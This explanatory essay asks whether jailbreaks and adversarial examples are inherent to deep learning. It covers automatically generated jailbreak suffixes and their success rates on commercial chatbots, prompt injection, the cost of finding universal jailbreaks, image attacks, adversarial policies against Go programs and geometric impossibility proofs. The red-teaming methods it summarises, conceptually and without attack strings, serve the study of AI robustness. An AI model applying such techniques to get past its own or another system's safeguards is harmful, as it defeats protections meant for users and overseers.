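# Are adversarial vulnerabilities in language models inherent to deep learning, and how durable is safety fine-tuning?

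## What does it mean to call a language model's weakness to attack inherent?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Its developers build it in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, they train the network on trillions of tokens of text, most of them from the internet. The resulting base model will continue nearly any text, including abuse and weapons recipes, because its training text contained such things. The developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of material: instructions with good answers, answers that human raters preferred, and dangerous requests followed by a refusal. Safety fine-tuning is the part of this second stage that teaches the model to decline harmful requests and follow its developer's rules. The model can learn this from a modest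 number of sample refusals because it generalises from them to requests that were not in the training set.

This works in ordinary use. Someone who asks a public chatbot outright for bomb-making instructions gets a refusal. But users soon found wordings that got round the refusals, often by putting the request in a story or a role. Such wordings are jailbreaks, inputs that make a model do what its safety training or other safeguards should have prevented. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets a model to produce a wide range of blocked behaviour.

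Researchers had been studying a related weakness in other neural networks for about ten years before chatbots became popular. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong, often with a change a person would ignore. In the standard example, an attacker changes the pixels of a pig photograph too slightly for anyone to see, and an image classifier labels it as something else. Researchers who work on images usually set a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. Language models have no agreed budget. An attacker may type anything, and the developer wants the model never to give a harmful answer.

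What counts as a successful attack depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) separates two cases. In the first, the user is the attacker and wants forbidden output, so the attack doesn't need to look normal. In the second, called prompt injection, the user is honest and a third party attacks through material the model processes, for instance by hiding instructions in an email that an automated assistant will open. The attacker may then have to be more discreet.

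### The 2023 study

In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues joined the two lines of research in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Earlier jailbreaks had taken human ingenuity, but theirs came from a program that produced suffixes, short strings of text that made a model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. They built the suffixes using small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and looked for ones that worked on many requests at once. One suffix built for the open model Vicuna-7B succeeded on 98% of a hundred harmful requests not used to build it. The figure for Llama-2-7B-Chat was 84%.

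The attack by Zou and colleagues drew attention because it transferred, meaning that an attack built on one model also worked on another. They made suffixes using two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, then added them to 388 harmful requests and tried these on commercial chatbots whose parameters they had never seen.

| Model | Harmful request alone | At least one suffix works |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
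| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 66.0% |

The right-hand column favors the attacker by allowing several tries per request. The single suffix built on both families of open model succeeded 47.4% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 29.1% on GPT-4. Vicuna's training partly explains the spread between models. Its makers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, so an attack built on Vicuna was more likely to work on GPT-3.5. Claude 2's chat interface seemed to have a filter in front of the model, though the team still got some harmful answers with extra work by hand. Zou and colleagues acknowledged that the lower rates on newer models were some evidence against the prediction that attacks would always win.

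Nobody knew why an attack string made for one model should work on another. In a 2023 talk, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Kolter, a coauthor of the study, guessed that the cause was overlap in the models' pretraining data. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, a 2025 paper, attributes it to similarities between the models' internal encodings.

On the study's project page, Zou and colleagues doubted whether developers could ever fully patch this behaviour. They wrote that comparable attacks on computer vision had gone unsolved for ten years, and that it was possible that "the very nature of deep learning models makes such threats inevitable." In the paper, they were a little more guarded and left open how anyone could adequately address the problem "(if at all)".

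This argument from precedent needs a reason to think that what holds for image classifiers also holds for language models. In a retrospective also titled *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues gave one, which is that language models rest on the same types of architecture that researchers already knew to be vulnerable. That is a fair reason to suspect an inherent weakness, but it falls well short of demonstrating one. The 2023 paper gives three reasons why hardly anyone uses the best defences for image classifiers: they take too much computing power, they make the classifier worse on ordinary images, and they stop only a narrow class of attacks. The first two are drawbacks that people could choose to accept. In the talk, Kolter said that the loss of quality on images is so large that "no one makes that trade-off". So even the original case for inevitability combines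 a claim about what is possible with a claim about which drawbacks people will accept.

### Whether an attack exists, and what it costs to find

Saying that some input breaks a model is different from saying that someone can find that input with little effort, and much of the dispute comes from people mistaking one claim for the other.

A month before the suffix study appeared, Carlini and colleagues showed that a failed attack was very weak evidence that no attack existed. They ran the best automatic text attacks of the time against Vicuna and got success rates between 0% and 8%. To find out whether the model was robust or the attacks were weak, they tested the attacks on problems known to have a solution. They used brute force on GPT-2, a small older model, to collect cases where some input was certain to produce a particular rare output, one with a chance of about one in a million. They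 then set the attacks to find such an input. The better attack, ARCA, solved 11.1% of the cases and the other, GBDA, solved 3.1%. With ten times as much text to work with, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. GPT-2 had no safety training and the outputs were harmless, so the test did not directly measure whether attacks could overcome refusals. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would break safety-trained models, and Carlini and Nasr, with other researchers, then published one.

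The claim that a jailbreak always exists and the claim that safety training is trivially easy to defeat call for different evidence. One successful jailbreak settles whether a model has any, but only a proof could show that it has none, because there are far too many possible inputs to search. Testers can measure how much effort a jailbreak takes, and that effort changes between models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes universal jailbreaks in every system the institute had tested, which supports the first claim. The institute also found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a researcher at the institute, put the change for some models at ten minutes to seven hours. Anyone making the second claim has to explain that difference.

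An attack that rarely works on one attempt can still succeed over many. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, lists in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* a 1.4% chance that one attempt breaks GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse. If attempts were independent, about fifty would give an attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once, though they are surely not fully independent. Repeating the same prompt can also change the result. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* generated ten answers to each jailbreak prompt, and nearly one prompt in five produced both the lowest possible harm score and the highest.

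### Four readings of "inherent"

The word has no settled meaning in this literature. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, still calls the vulnerability inherent, and blames the models' cooperative habits and their tendency to carry on with whatever text they have begun. That diagnosis could not apply to an image classifier, so it cannot be what Zou and colleagues had in mind. At least four claims are in circulation:

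1. Every classifier that works on high-dimensional inputs has adversarial examples.
2. Every neural network trained by gradient descent has them.
3. Every model that keeps a harmful ability and merely learns to withhold it can be made to use it.
4. Every system is open to attack if nobody can state its rules exactly.

**High dimensions.** A small colour photograph consists of more than a hundred thousand numbers, and a tiny change to each can add up to a large change in the classifier's verdict. On this reading the trouble is geometric, and no choice of training method will remove it. A safety-trained model is in part a classifier too, since it sorts requests into those it answers and those it declines. Support would have to come from a proof whose assumptions hold for real images or real text. A single classifier that was both accurate and robust would refute it. (It has to be both: a model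 that refuses everything has no jailbreaks and no users.)

People seem to be the obvious counterexample. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls the gap between humans and machines "astonishingly large" and says that attackers can often make a classifier with superhuman accuracy score below the least informed person. The paper adds that some adversarial images do seem to fool people who have very little time to look. Nobody can compute an attack on a human brain as they can on a network, so people may seem robust partly because attacks on them are harder to find. Still, the size of the gap suggests that high dimensions alone don't explain how badly machines do.

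Developers train a network by gradient descent, repeatedly making small changes to its parameters in the direction that most reduces its error. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini pointed out that the same calculation, applied to an image instead of the parameters, quickly produces an adversarial example close to the original. The claim that gradient descent causes the weakness to attack would gain support if every architecture trained this way had the weakness and some other kind of learner, equally accurate on the same data, did not. A network trained by gradient descent that stayed robust would refute the claim.

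An experiment by Carlini and colleagues shows how easy it is to misread the evidence on whether this weakness is inherent. They attacked four language models that accept images, and all four produced the chosen toxic text every time. But the attack on LLaVA needed an average distortion of 0.86, by a standard measure of distance, while the others needed between 2.5 and 3.9. Design choices changed how much the attack had to alter the image, but not whether it succeeded.

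The weakness may instead come from the data. Training sets may contain what researchers call non-robust features, patterns that help prediction but mean nothing to a person. Kolter leaned towards this explanation. If it is right, any system that learns every useful pattern in its data will have the weakness, however its makers train it.

Kolter says that fine-tuning does not erase harmful knowledge and that developers have "just kind of plastered over it". *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves a formal version of this idea. Within the paper's framework, if a model has a nonzero chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt exists that triggers it, and longer prompts can make the behaviour more likely. The theorem does not show that an attacker with a normal budget could find such a prompt.

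Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that no attack can extract knowledge a model does not have. This gives this reading the clearest test of the four. If it is right, attacks should fail once the dangerous knowledge is removed, but keep succeeding while it remains, however much refusal training the developer adds. A model that kept the knowledge and still withstood determined attackers would count against this reading. The test is hard to run because a model may fail to produce a fact that is still in its parameters, and because knowledge about bioweapons overlaps with ordinary virology.

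If this reading is correct, the fault lies in teaching a model everything and adding the refusals at the end. Zou and colleagues said something close to this when they called for alternatives to after-the-fact repair. "The nature of deep learning" would not be to blame, since a human expert sworn to secrecy is in much the same position.

Rando and colleagues observe that "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers who need to score an attack commonly ask another language model whether the output was harmful, but that model has no exact definition to apply either. Without one, a developer cannot prove that a model will never produce harmful output. If the missing definition were the root cause of the weakness, systems with exact rules should be much easier to secure.

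Exact rules have not removed the weakness so far. Image classifiers have an exact rule (for example, if no pixel changes by more than 8/255, the label must stay the same), but after a decade researchers still can't build classifiers that reliably follow it. Carlini and colleagues scored their image attacks on language models against a fixed list of forbidden words, and the attacks still succeeded every time. A vague rule therefore can't be the whole cause. An exact rule does allow a check outside the network, since a few lines of ordinary code can block every output that contains a listed word. No such code exists for "harmful", which makes the weakness harder to contain, whatever its cause.

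### The view that the gaps can be filled

A more ordinary alternative to all four is that safety training left out certain kinds of input, or the safeguards around the model failed to check for them, and that a developer who does the work can fix these gaps. If so, robustness should increase with effort and differ a great deal between models of broadly similar design.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as a method that works on more than 75% of requests in a field such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. In July 2026 the cost was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol among 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 that experts had put together. They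 concluded that developers could prevent the failures with publicly described methods that competitors already use.

Better models are not automatically more robust, either. Davies reported that general capability accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, and credited gains in robustness to investment in engineering. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) likewise found that size did not predict robustness across seven small open models. It also found that the models' ranking depended on how success was measured, which is a reason to be cautious about any such ranking.

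How much this counts against inherence depends on what one thinks the engineering has fixed. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to their target through repeated queries, and they say that finding no jailbreak does not guarantee security. Several of the defences they recommend, such as separate filters on inputs and outputs, work outside the network, so they can make a system very hard to break without making the model itself any less vulnerable. A stronger claim is that training itself can remove the weakness. Strong evidence for that would be a model without any filters whose refusals held against attackers who knew how it had been trained and used methods its training had not covered. If every round of patching were instead followed by a new attack that took about as much effort as before, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

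Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may well be harder to attack. They see most of that as progress against the average attack, and think robustness to the worst-case attack has barely improved.

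## Why have adversarial examples persisted in image classifiers and game-playing systems?

Zou and colleagues cited ten years of failed attempts to solve adversarial examples in computer vision as a reason to expect future attempts to fail. The strength of this argument depends on what researchers tried in those years and how it failed.

The record starts with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they searched for the smallest change that would make a network mislabel an image it had classified correctly. They found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied, and the changes were hard to see. On one small network that read handwritten digits, adversarial changes averaging 0.058 (with pixel values from 0 to 1) caused an error on every image, while random noise of size 0.1 caused none, so the size of the change alone didn't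 explain the errors. Some of the altered images also fooled networks with a different number of layers, or networks trained on a separate half of the data, which means the effect couldn't be an accident of one training run.

### How tiny changes add up

Researchers at first suspected that deep networks were too nonlinear. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that they were too linear. Their argument begins with the simplest classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Call the weights w, the image x and the attacker's change η. The output for the altered image is

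w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

If no value may change by more than ε, the attacker can increase the output most by raising every value with a positive weight by ε and lowering every value with a negative weight by ε. These small effects add up to an increase of εmn, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight.

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 150,528 values. If an attacker changes each value by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, and the weights average 0.01 in size, the output moves by 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9. If the classifier converts its output to a probability with a logistic function, that change can take the probability from 5% to 95%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically move the output by about 0.015 if every weight were exactly 0.01 in size.

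Deep networks aren't linear overall, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because that makes them easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated a network as linear near a given image and used a single gradient calculation to decide which way to push each pixel. On handwritten digits, with a fairly large ε of 0.25, the error rate was 99.9% for a shallow linear classifier and 89.4% for a deeper network, which counts against depth as the cause. Goodfellow and colleagues defended deep networks because, with enough units, they can in principle represent a function that resists small changes to the input, while a shallow linear classifier cannot. But training isn't guaranteed to find that function.

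More recent measurements suggest that ordinary training is far from finding it. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) repeatedly started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned it to a class with over 90% confidence. They then measured how many dimensions the resulting images spread across. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, where each image has 3,072 values. The images an ordinary network confidently assigned to a class spread across about 3,060 dimensions, while real photographs of the same class spread across about ten. If the region a network labels "cat" fills nearly the whole space of possible images, any photograph of a dog will be close to it. This network correctly classified 94.78% of unaltered test images and 0% of attacked ones.

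Across 18 networks, Salvatore and colleagues found that robust accuracy (the share of images a network still classifies correctly under attack) was higher when the regions of images a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", had fewer dimensions. This is a correlation, and a smaller region may describe robustness as much as cause it. Other researchers attribute the vulnerability to non-robust features in the data.

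### Defences that hid the problem

Most published defences failed because they disrupted the attacker's usual search method without removing the adversarial examples. An attacker usually finds an adversarial example by following the gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the network's error. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes several ways a defence can spoil the gradient. Some defences include a step that has no usable derivative. Others add randomness, so the gradient differs on every run, or chain together so many passes through a network that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes.

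All of these stop a standard attack, so the defence looks excellent in tests. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) presented attacks suited to each case, and they defeated seven of the nine defences tested, all accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

Researchers learned from this to test each defence with adaptive attacks, which they design knowing how it works. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got round thirteen more defences from leading conferences, even though the inventors of each had attempted an adaptive test. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated and need careful tuning to each defence.

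Twenty failed defences are a good reason to distrust a new one, particularly if only its inventors have tested it, but they are much weaker evidence that no sound defence exists. Many of these methods never made the network more robust, so their failure doesn't show what happens when a method does.

### Training on the attacks

Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacks generated against it, has held up better. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early form on handwritten digits, the error rate on attacked images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving errors at 86% to 90%. However, the 17.9% figure overstated the network's robustness because the test used the same one-step attack as the training.

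*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made the stronger, multi-step version standard. Its aim takes one line:

min over θ of the average, over images x with labels y, of ( max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ), with no entry of δ larger than ε

Here f_θ is the network with parameters θ, and L is its error. The inner problem represents the attacker, who looks for the allowed change δ that raises the error most. The outer problem represents the developer, who adjusts the parameters to reduce that worst-case error. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the training program approximates it. It changes the image over several steps, each in the direction that raises the error, and after each step it brings any pixel that has changed too much back within the limit.

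The extra steps in adversarial training require much more computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that the usual ten-step version takes nine times as much as ordinary training. One-step versions take less but are prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network abruptly loses its resistance to stronger attacks while its training error still looks normal. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports a fast method that failed this way in about half its runs. With a safeguard added, all four runs avoided the failure and reached about 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The only method in the comparison that did better was a multi-step one that took several times as much computation.

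Adversarial training also comes without a guarantee, because a stronger attack than the one used in training may exist. Randomised smoothing does offer a guarantee. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, and answers with the label that the network gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the network gives the winning label with probability p, above one half, then no change to the image shorter than

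R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The proof holds for any network, because moving the image slightly can only slightly change the mixture of noisy copies that the network sees.

The system can only estimate p by running the network on noisy copies of the image. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which makes R about 2.46σ. With σ at 0.25, R is 0.62. An attacker who changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the usual limit, makes a change of length 1.74. Guaranteeing the label against a change that large would take noise with σ of about 0.7, on pixels that only run from 0 to 1. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise of size 1 to handwritten digits, the digits were barely readable and accuracy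 fell to 51%. Using a hundred times as many copies would raise the multiplier from 2.46 to only about 3.8. The guarantee therefore takes a thousand runs of the network for one answer, and the noise it needs also makes ordinary images harder to classify.

Researchers who work on guarantees therefore report certified accuracy, which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines as the share of test images that a verifier proves the network will label correctly under every allowed change. It can't exceed the accuracy measured by attacking the same network with the same budget, because a failed attack doesn't prove that no other attack would succeed.

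### Where robust accuracy stands

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. It restricts entry to exclude defences that only make the gradient less useful to attackers. Its scores are still upper limits, since a better attack could lower them. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 RobustBench entries with undefended classifiers to see how much accuracy they had lost on unaltered images.

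| Test | Largest change per value | Average robust accuracy of all entries | Accuracy on unaltered images: average shortfall of the ten most robust entries against the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 53.4% | 5.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 32.1% | 21.2 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 46.7% | 13.1 points |

The shortfall somewhat overstates how much robustness reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary models also have better architectures. Across all 98 CIFAR-10 entries, the average gap to the best ordinary model is 12.0 points. For the 96 entries that Bunzel could compare with an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture, the average gap is 7.6 points.

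The best CIFAR-10 entry has 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images. It uses a method from *MeanSparse* (2024) that filters out small variations in the internal signals of an adversarially trained network. The record before 2024 was about 71%, and the newest CIFAR-10 entries in Bunzel's July 2026 study date from 2024. Progress may have stalled, or people may have stopped submitting to this test.

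More computing power alone looks like a poor way to close the rest of the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with between 6 and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images, and fitted the error to a formula. For training images of perfect quality the formula is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, E, α and β are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but E does not. Guided by the formula, the team reached 73.71% robust accuracy, a record at the time, with over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They estimated that human-level performance would take about 10³⁰, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. Even unlimited computing power would leave robust accuracy near 90%.

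Extrapolating from 10²¹ operations to 10³⁰ deserves some suspicion, but the team had a separate reason to believe in the ceiling. Three of its members classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the team's best network, and they did far worse on these than on the originals. If they had classified all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, almost exactly the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that after the attack the original label no longer described the picture well. Some showed nothing clearly, and others looked convincingly like a different kind of object.

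Part of the remaining failure on CIFAR-10 comes from a fault in the test, which requires the label to stay the same even though an allowed change can turn a horse into something else. With the invalid images removed, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The fault doesn't explain the 17-point gap between them. The human figure is generous, since nobody designed the images to fool people.

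*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that ordinary networks become more robust as they grow, with a tenfold increase in parameters cutting average attack success by about 13 points. But that average covers masks, random changes and image corruptions, so it is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who searches for the worst possible change. Against such an attacker, the ordinary network that Salvatore and colleagues tested classified nothing correctly.

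### Superhuman Go programs lose to bad players

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. Go programs seem likely to be robust, because they learn by playing against an opponent that is trying to beat them, and the best are far stronger than any human. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, combines a neural network that judges positions with a search through future moves. More search, measured in visits per move, makes it stronger.

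Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters. When KataGo played without search, the first version beat it by getting it to pass too early. With a hard-coded rule about passing, KataGo lost none of 1,000 games to that attack. The team then repeated the training against the patched program and got a different attack.

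Training the new adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, where each move takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware, it won 72% of 50 games. Amateurs can beat the adversary, but it beats KataGo by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until just before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the method from game records and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

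KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary eventually stopped working, winning none of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further and won 47% of 400 games against that version at 4,096 visits, again by capturing a ring. The extra training took about half as much computing power as the original attack.

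In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested more serious defences. The first was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds of training in which an adversary learned to beat KataGo and KataGo learned to beat the adversary. The third was a new program that replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Newly trained adversaries beat all three.

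| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
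| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack was new. It got KataGo to give up two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped it from recapturing. The adversary behind it had used 6% as much computing power as KataGo. Nearly all the other attacks were variants of the ring attack, with differences that hardly matter to a human player. KataGo's developer made the same point in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's article about the research.

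The most telling result is that KataGo kept losing to versions of one trick. After Wang and colleagues exposed the weakness, KataGo's developers trained the program on examples of it. KataGo learned to handle those examples but not the general idea, which human amateurs pick up easily. The vision transformer result rules out convolutional networks as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues were left with two possible causes, self-play training and deep learning in general, which their experiments can't separate.

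The defences did make KataGo harder to attack. The adversary that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits won only 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*. After the nine rounds, the separately trained adversary levelled off at a 4% win rate against 4,096 visits, a setting at which the original attack had beaten the undefended KataGo nearly every time. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. They think a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, and Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more adversarial training would make KataGo impractical to exploit, but neither idea has been properly tested.

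### From pixels and stones to text

The Go results considerably strengthen the argument from precedent, because text is more like Go than like a photograph. If the only evidence came from images, the vulnerability might be specific to changing thousands of pixels by invisible amounts. In Go, an attacker plays ordinary legal moves from a short list, all of them visible, and can make the position as strange as the rules allow.

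Still, both histories cover only the methods people have tried. The image defences that lasted are mostly variations on adversarial training, and the Go programs that lost all learned by self-play. Finding the same weakness in two such different tasks is good evidence that it will turn up in a third, and that nobody will remove it by accident while making models more capable. But it isn't evidence that the weakness is necessary. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from roughly zero to three quarters, which suggests that neural networks can learn at least some resistance to attack.

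Some of the reasons image classifiers fail don't apply to text. The linear argument assumes that an attacker can change each of an image's 150,528 values by 1/255. In text, an attacker has to swap one token for another, and finding a good swap is a harder search. That may be why the text attacks that Carlini and colleagues tested did so much worse than their image attacks.

The lack of a perturbation budget makes language models harder to defend, because adversarial training has no well-defined worst-case attack to approximate. Developers have to choose which attacks to train against, much as KataGo's developers chose which ring positions to include. Salvatore and colleagues suspect that getting a model to behave well across all possible text and images may be even harder than the problem vision researchers have failed to solve.

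But the standard image test is also harsher than real life in some ways. The attacker gets the network's parameters, and the classifier must pick one of ten labels however suspicious the image looks. A chatbot can decline to answer, though refusals will annoy some honest users, and its developer can keep the parameters secret. In both Go studies, the adversary could likewise train for as long as it needed against a program that never changed. A company that runs a chatbot can look for attacks in progress and update the model in response. Tseng and colleagues include such defences among the approaches they think worth trying.

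## Do proofs show that every classifier must have adversarial examples?

A proof could show that the next defence will fail, which ten years of failed defences can't. In 2018 several groups published theorems showing that every classifier, whatever its design, has adversarial examples if the distribution of the data meets certain assumptions. Much of the argument since then has been about whether real images meet them.

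### Errors on a high-dimensional sphere

The theorems rest on a geometric fact called concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, if a set contains at least half of all points, nearly every other point is close to it, whatever the set's shape.

If a classifier gets 1% of the points on a sphere of radius 1 wrong, the errors are as far as possible from the other points when they form a single round cap, such as one centered on the north pole. (This follows from an isoperimetric inequality, related to the rule that a circle encloses the most area for its perimeter.) On an ordinary globe, the cap would end at about 78 degrees north, and every point in the southern hemisphere would be at least 1.37 from it, measured along the surface.

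In 10,000 dimensions the same cap reaches almost to the equator. The squares of a point's 10,000 coordinates must add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 0.01 in size. That includes the coordinate for height above the equator, which very nearly follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.01. The top 1% of a normal distribution begins 2.326 standard deviations above the middle, so the cap comes down to a height of 0.023. Every point in the northern hemisphere is therefore within about

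Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n = 2.326/100 ≈ 0.023

of an error, where μ is the share of errors, n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Since the cap was the best case, at least half of all points lie this close to an error for any arrangement of the errors. Two random points on this sphere are typically 1.41 apart. Greater accuracy helps surprisingly little: with one error in a million, the distance only doubles, to 0.048.

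Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved a bound of this form and tested it on the artificial task of telling points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3. In 500 dimensions, a network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. An attack still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The team also tested three architectures, and the errors of each were about as far away as the theorem allows for its error rate.

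However, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) pointed out in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* that this task has an easy robust solution, because a classifier only has to measure how far the point is from the centre. When Gilmer and colleagues trained a network of squaring units on unlimited fresh data, it reached a perfect solution and had no adversarial examples. The theorem links adversarial examples to ordinary errors, so it does not show that a classifier without errors must have adversarial examples.

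Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to every space with the concentration property. If a classifier errs on 1% of inputs, concentration implies that at least half of all inputs are close to an error. Applying the property again to that half shows that nearly all inputs are close to it, and therefore fairly close to an error. On the 10,000-dimensional sphere, doubling the distance from 0.023 to 0.047 raises the share of points near an error from half to 99%. Their theorem also covers inputs made of n independent parts, where the number of parts an attacker needs to change grows only as √n. For such inputs, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an attacker can also find the changes in a feasible amount of time.

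### From spheres to photographs

Photographs don't lie on a sphere. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, moved the argument to a cube in which every pixel value runs from 0 to 1. They consider a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the cube. For a random image from that class, the probability that the classifier either gets it wrong or changes its answer after some change of length ε or less is at least

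1 − U exp(−2πε²)/(2πε)

Here U measures crowding. It is the density of the class at its densest point, compared with an even spread over the whole cube.

The strength of the guarantee depends on U. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values. If a class were spread evenly over the cube, U would be 1, and a change of length 1 would be enough to make the classifier get 99.97% of its images wrong, in a cube whose diagonal is 55. If the class instead filled only a smaller cube, half as wide in every direction, U would be 2 to the power of 3,072. The formula would then guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18, which is more than the typical distance of about 11 between two images in the class. Real images are crowded together because neighbouring pixels tend to match, but nobody knows the true value of U. The cube theorem is also very weak when the attacker has a separate limit on the change to each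 pixel, as in the standard tests.

Shafahi and colleagues also showed that having more dimensions doesn't in itself make classifiers easier to attack. They enlarged handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. This adds dimensions, but the best robustness any classifier could achieve stays the same relative to the size of the image. Digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have about as many values as CIFAR-10 photographs, yet the photographs were far easier to attack, even after adversarial training. The researchers attributed this to the greater complexity of photographs. They called the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the strength of the attacker and the measure of distance.

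Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed instead that images come from a generator, a smooth function that turns d normally distributed random numbers into an image. Suppose that moving those numbers a distance t moves the image by at most L times t, and that no class contains more than half of the images. Then for any classifier, some change of length 2L or less alters the label of over 80% of images. An image typically has a length of about √d on the same scale, so the change is relatively small when d is large and the generator is smooth. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that two accurate classifiers would share many of these changes, which would explain why attacks transfer between models.

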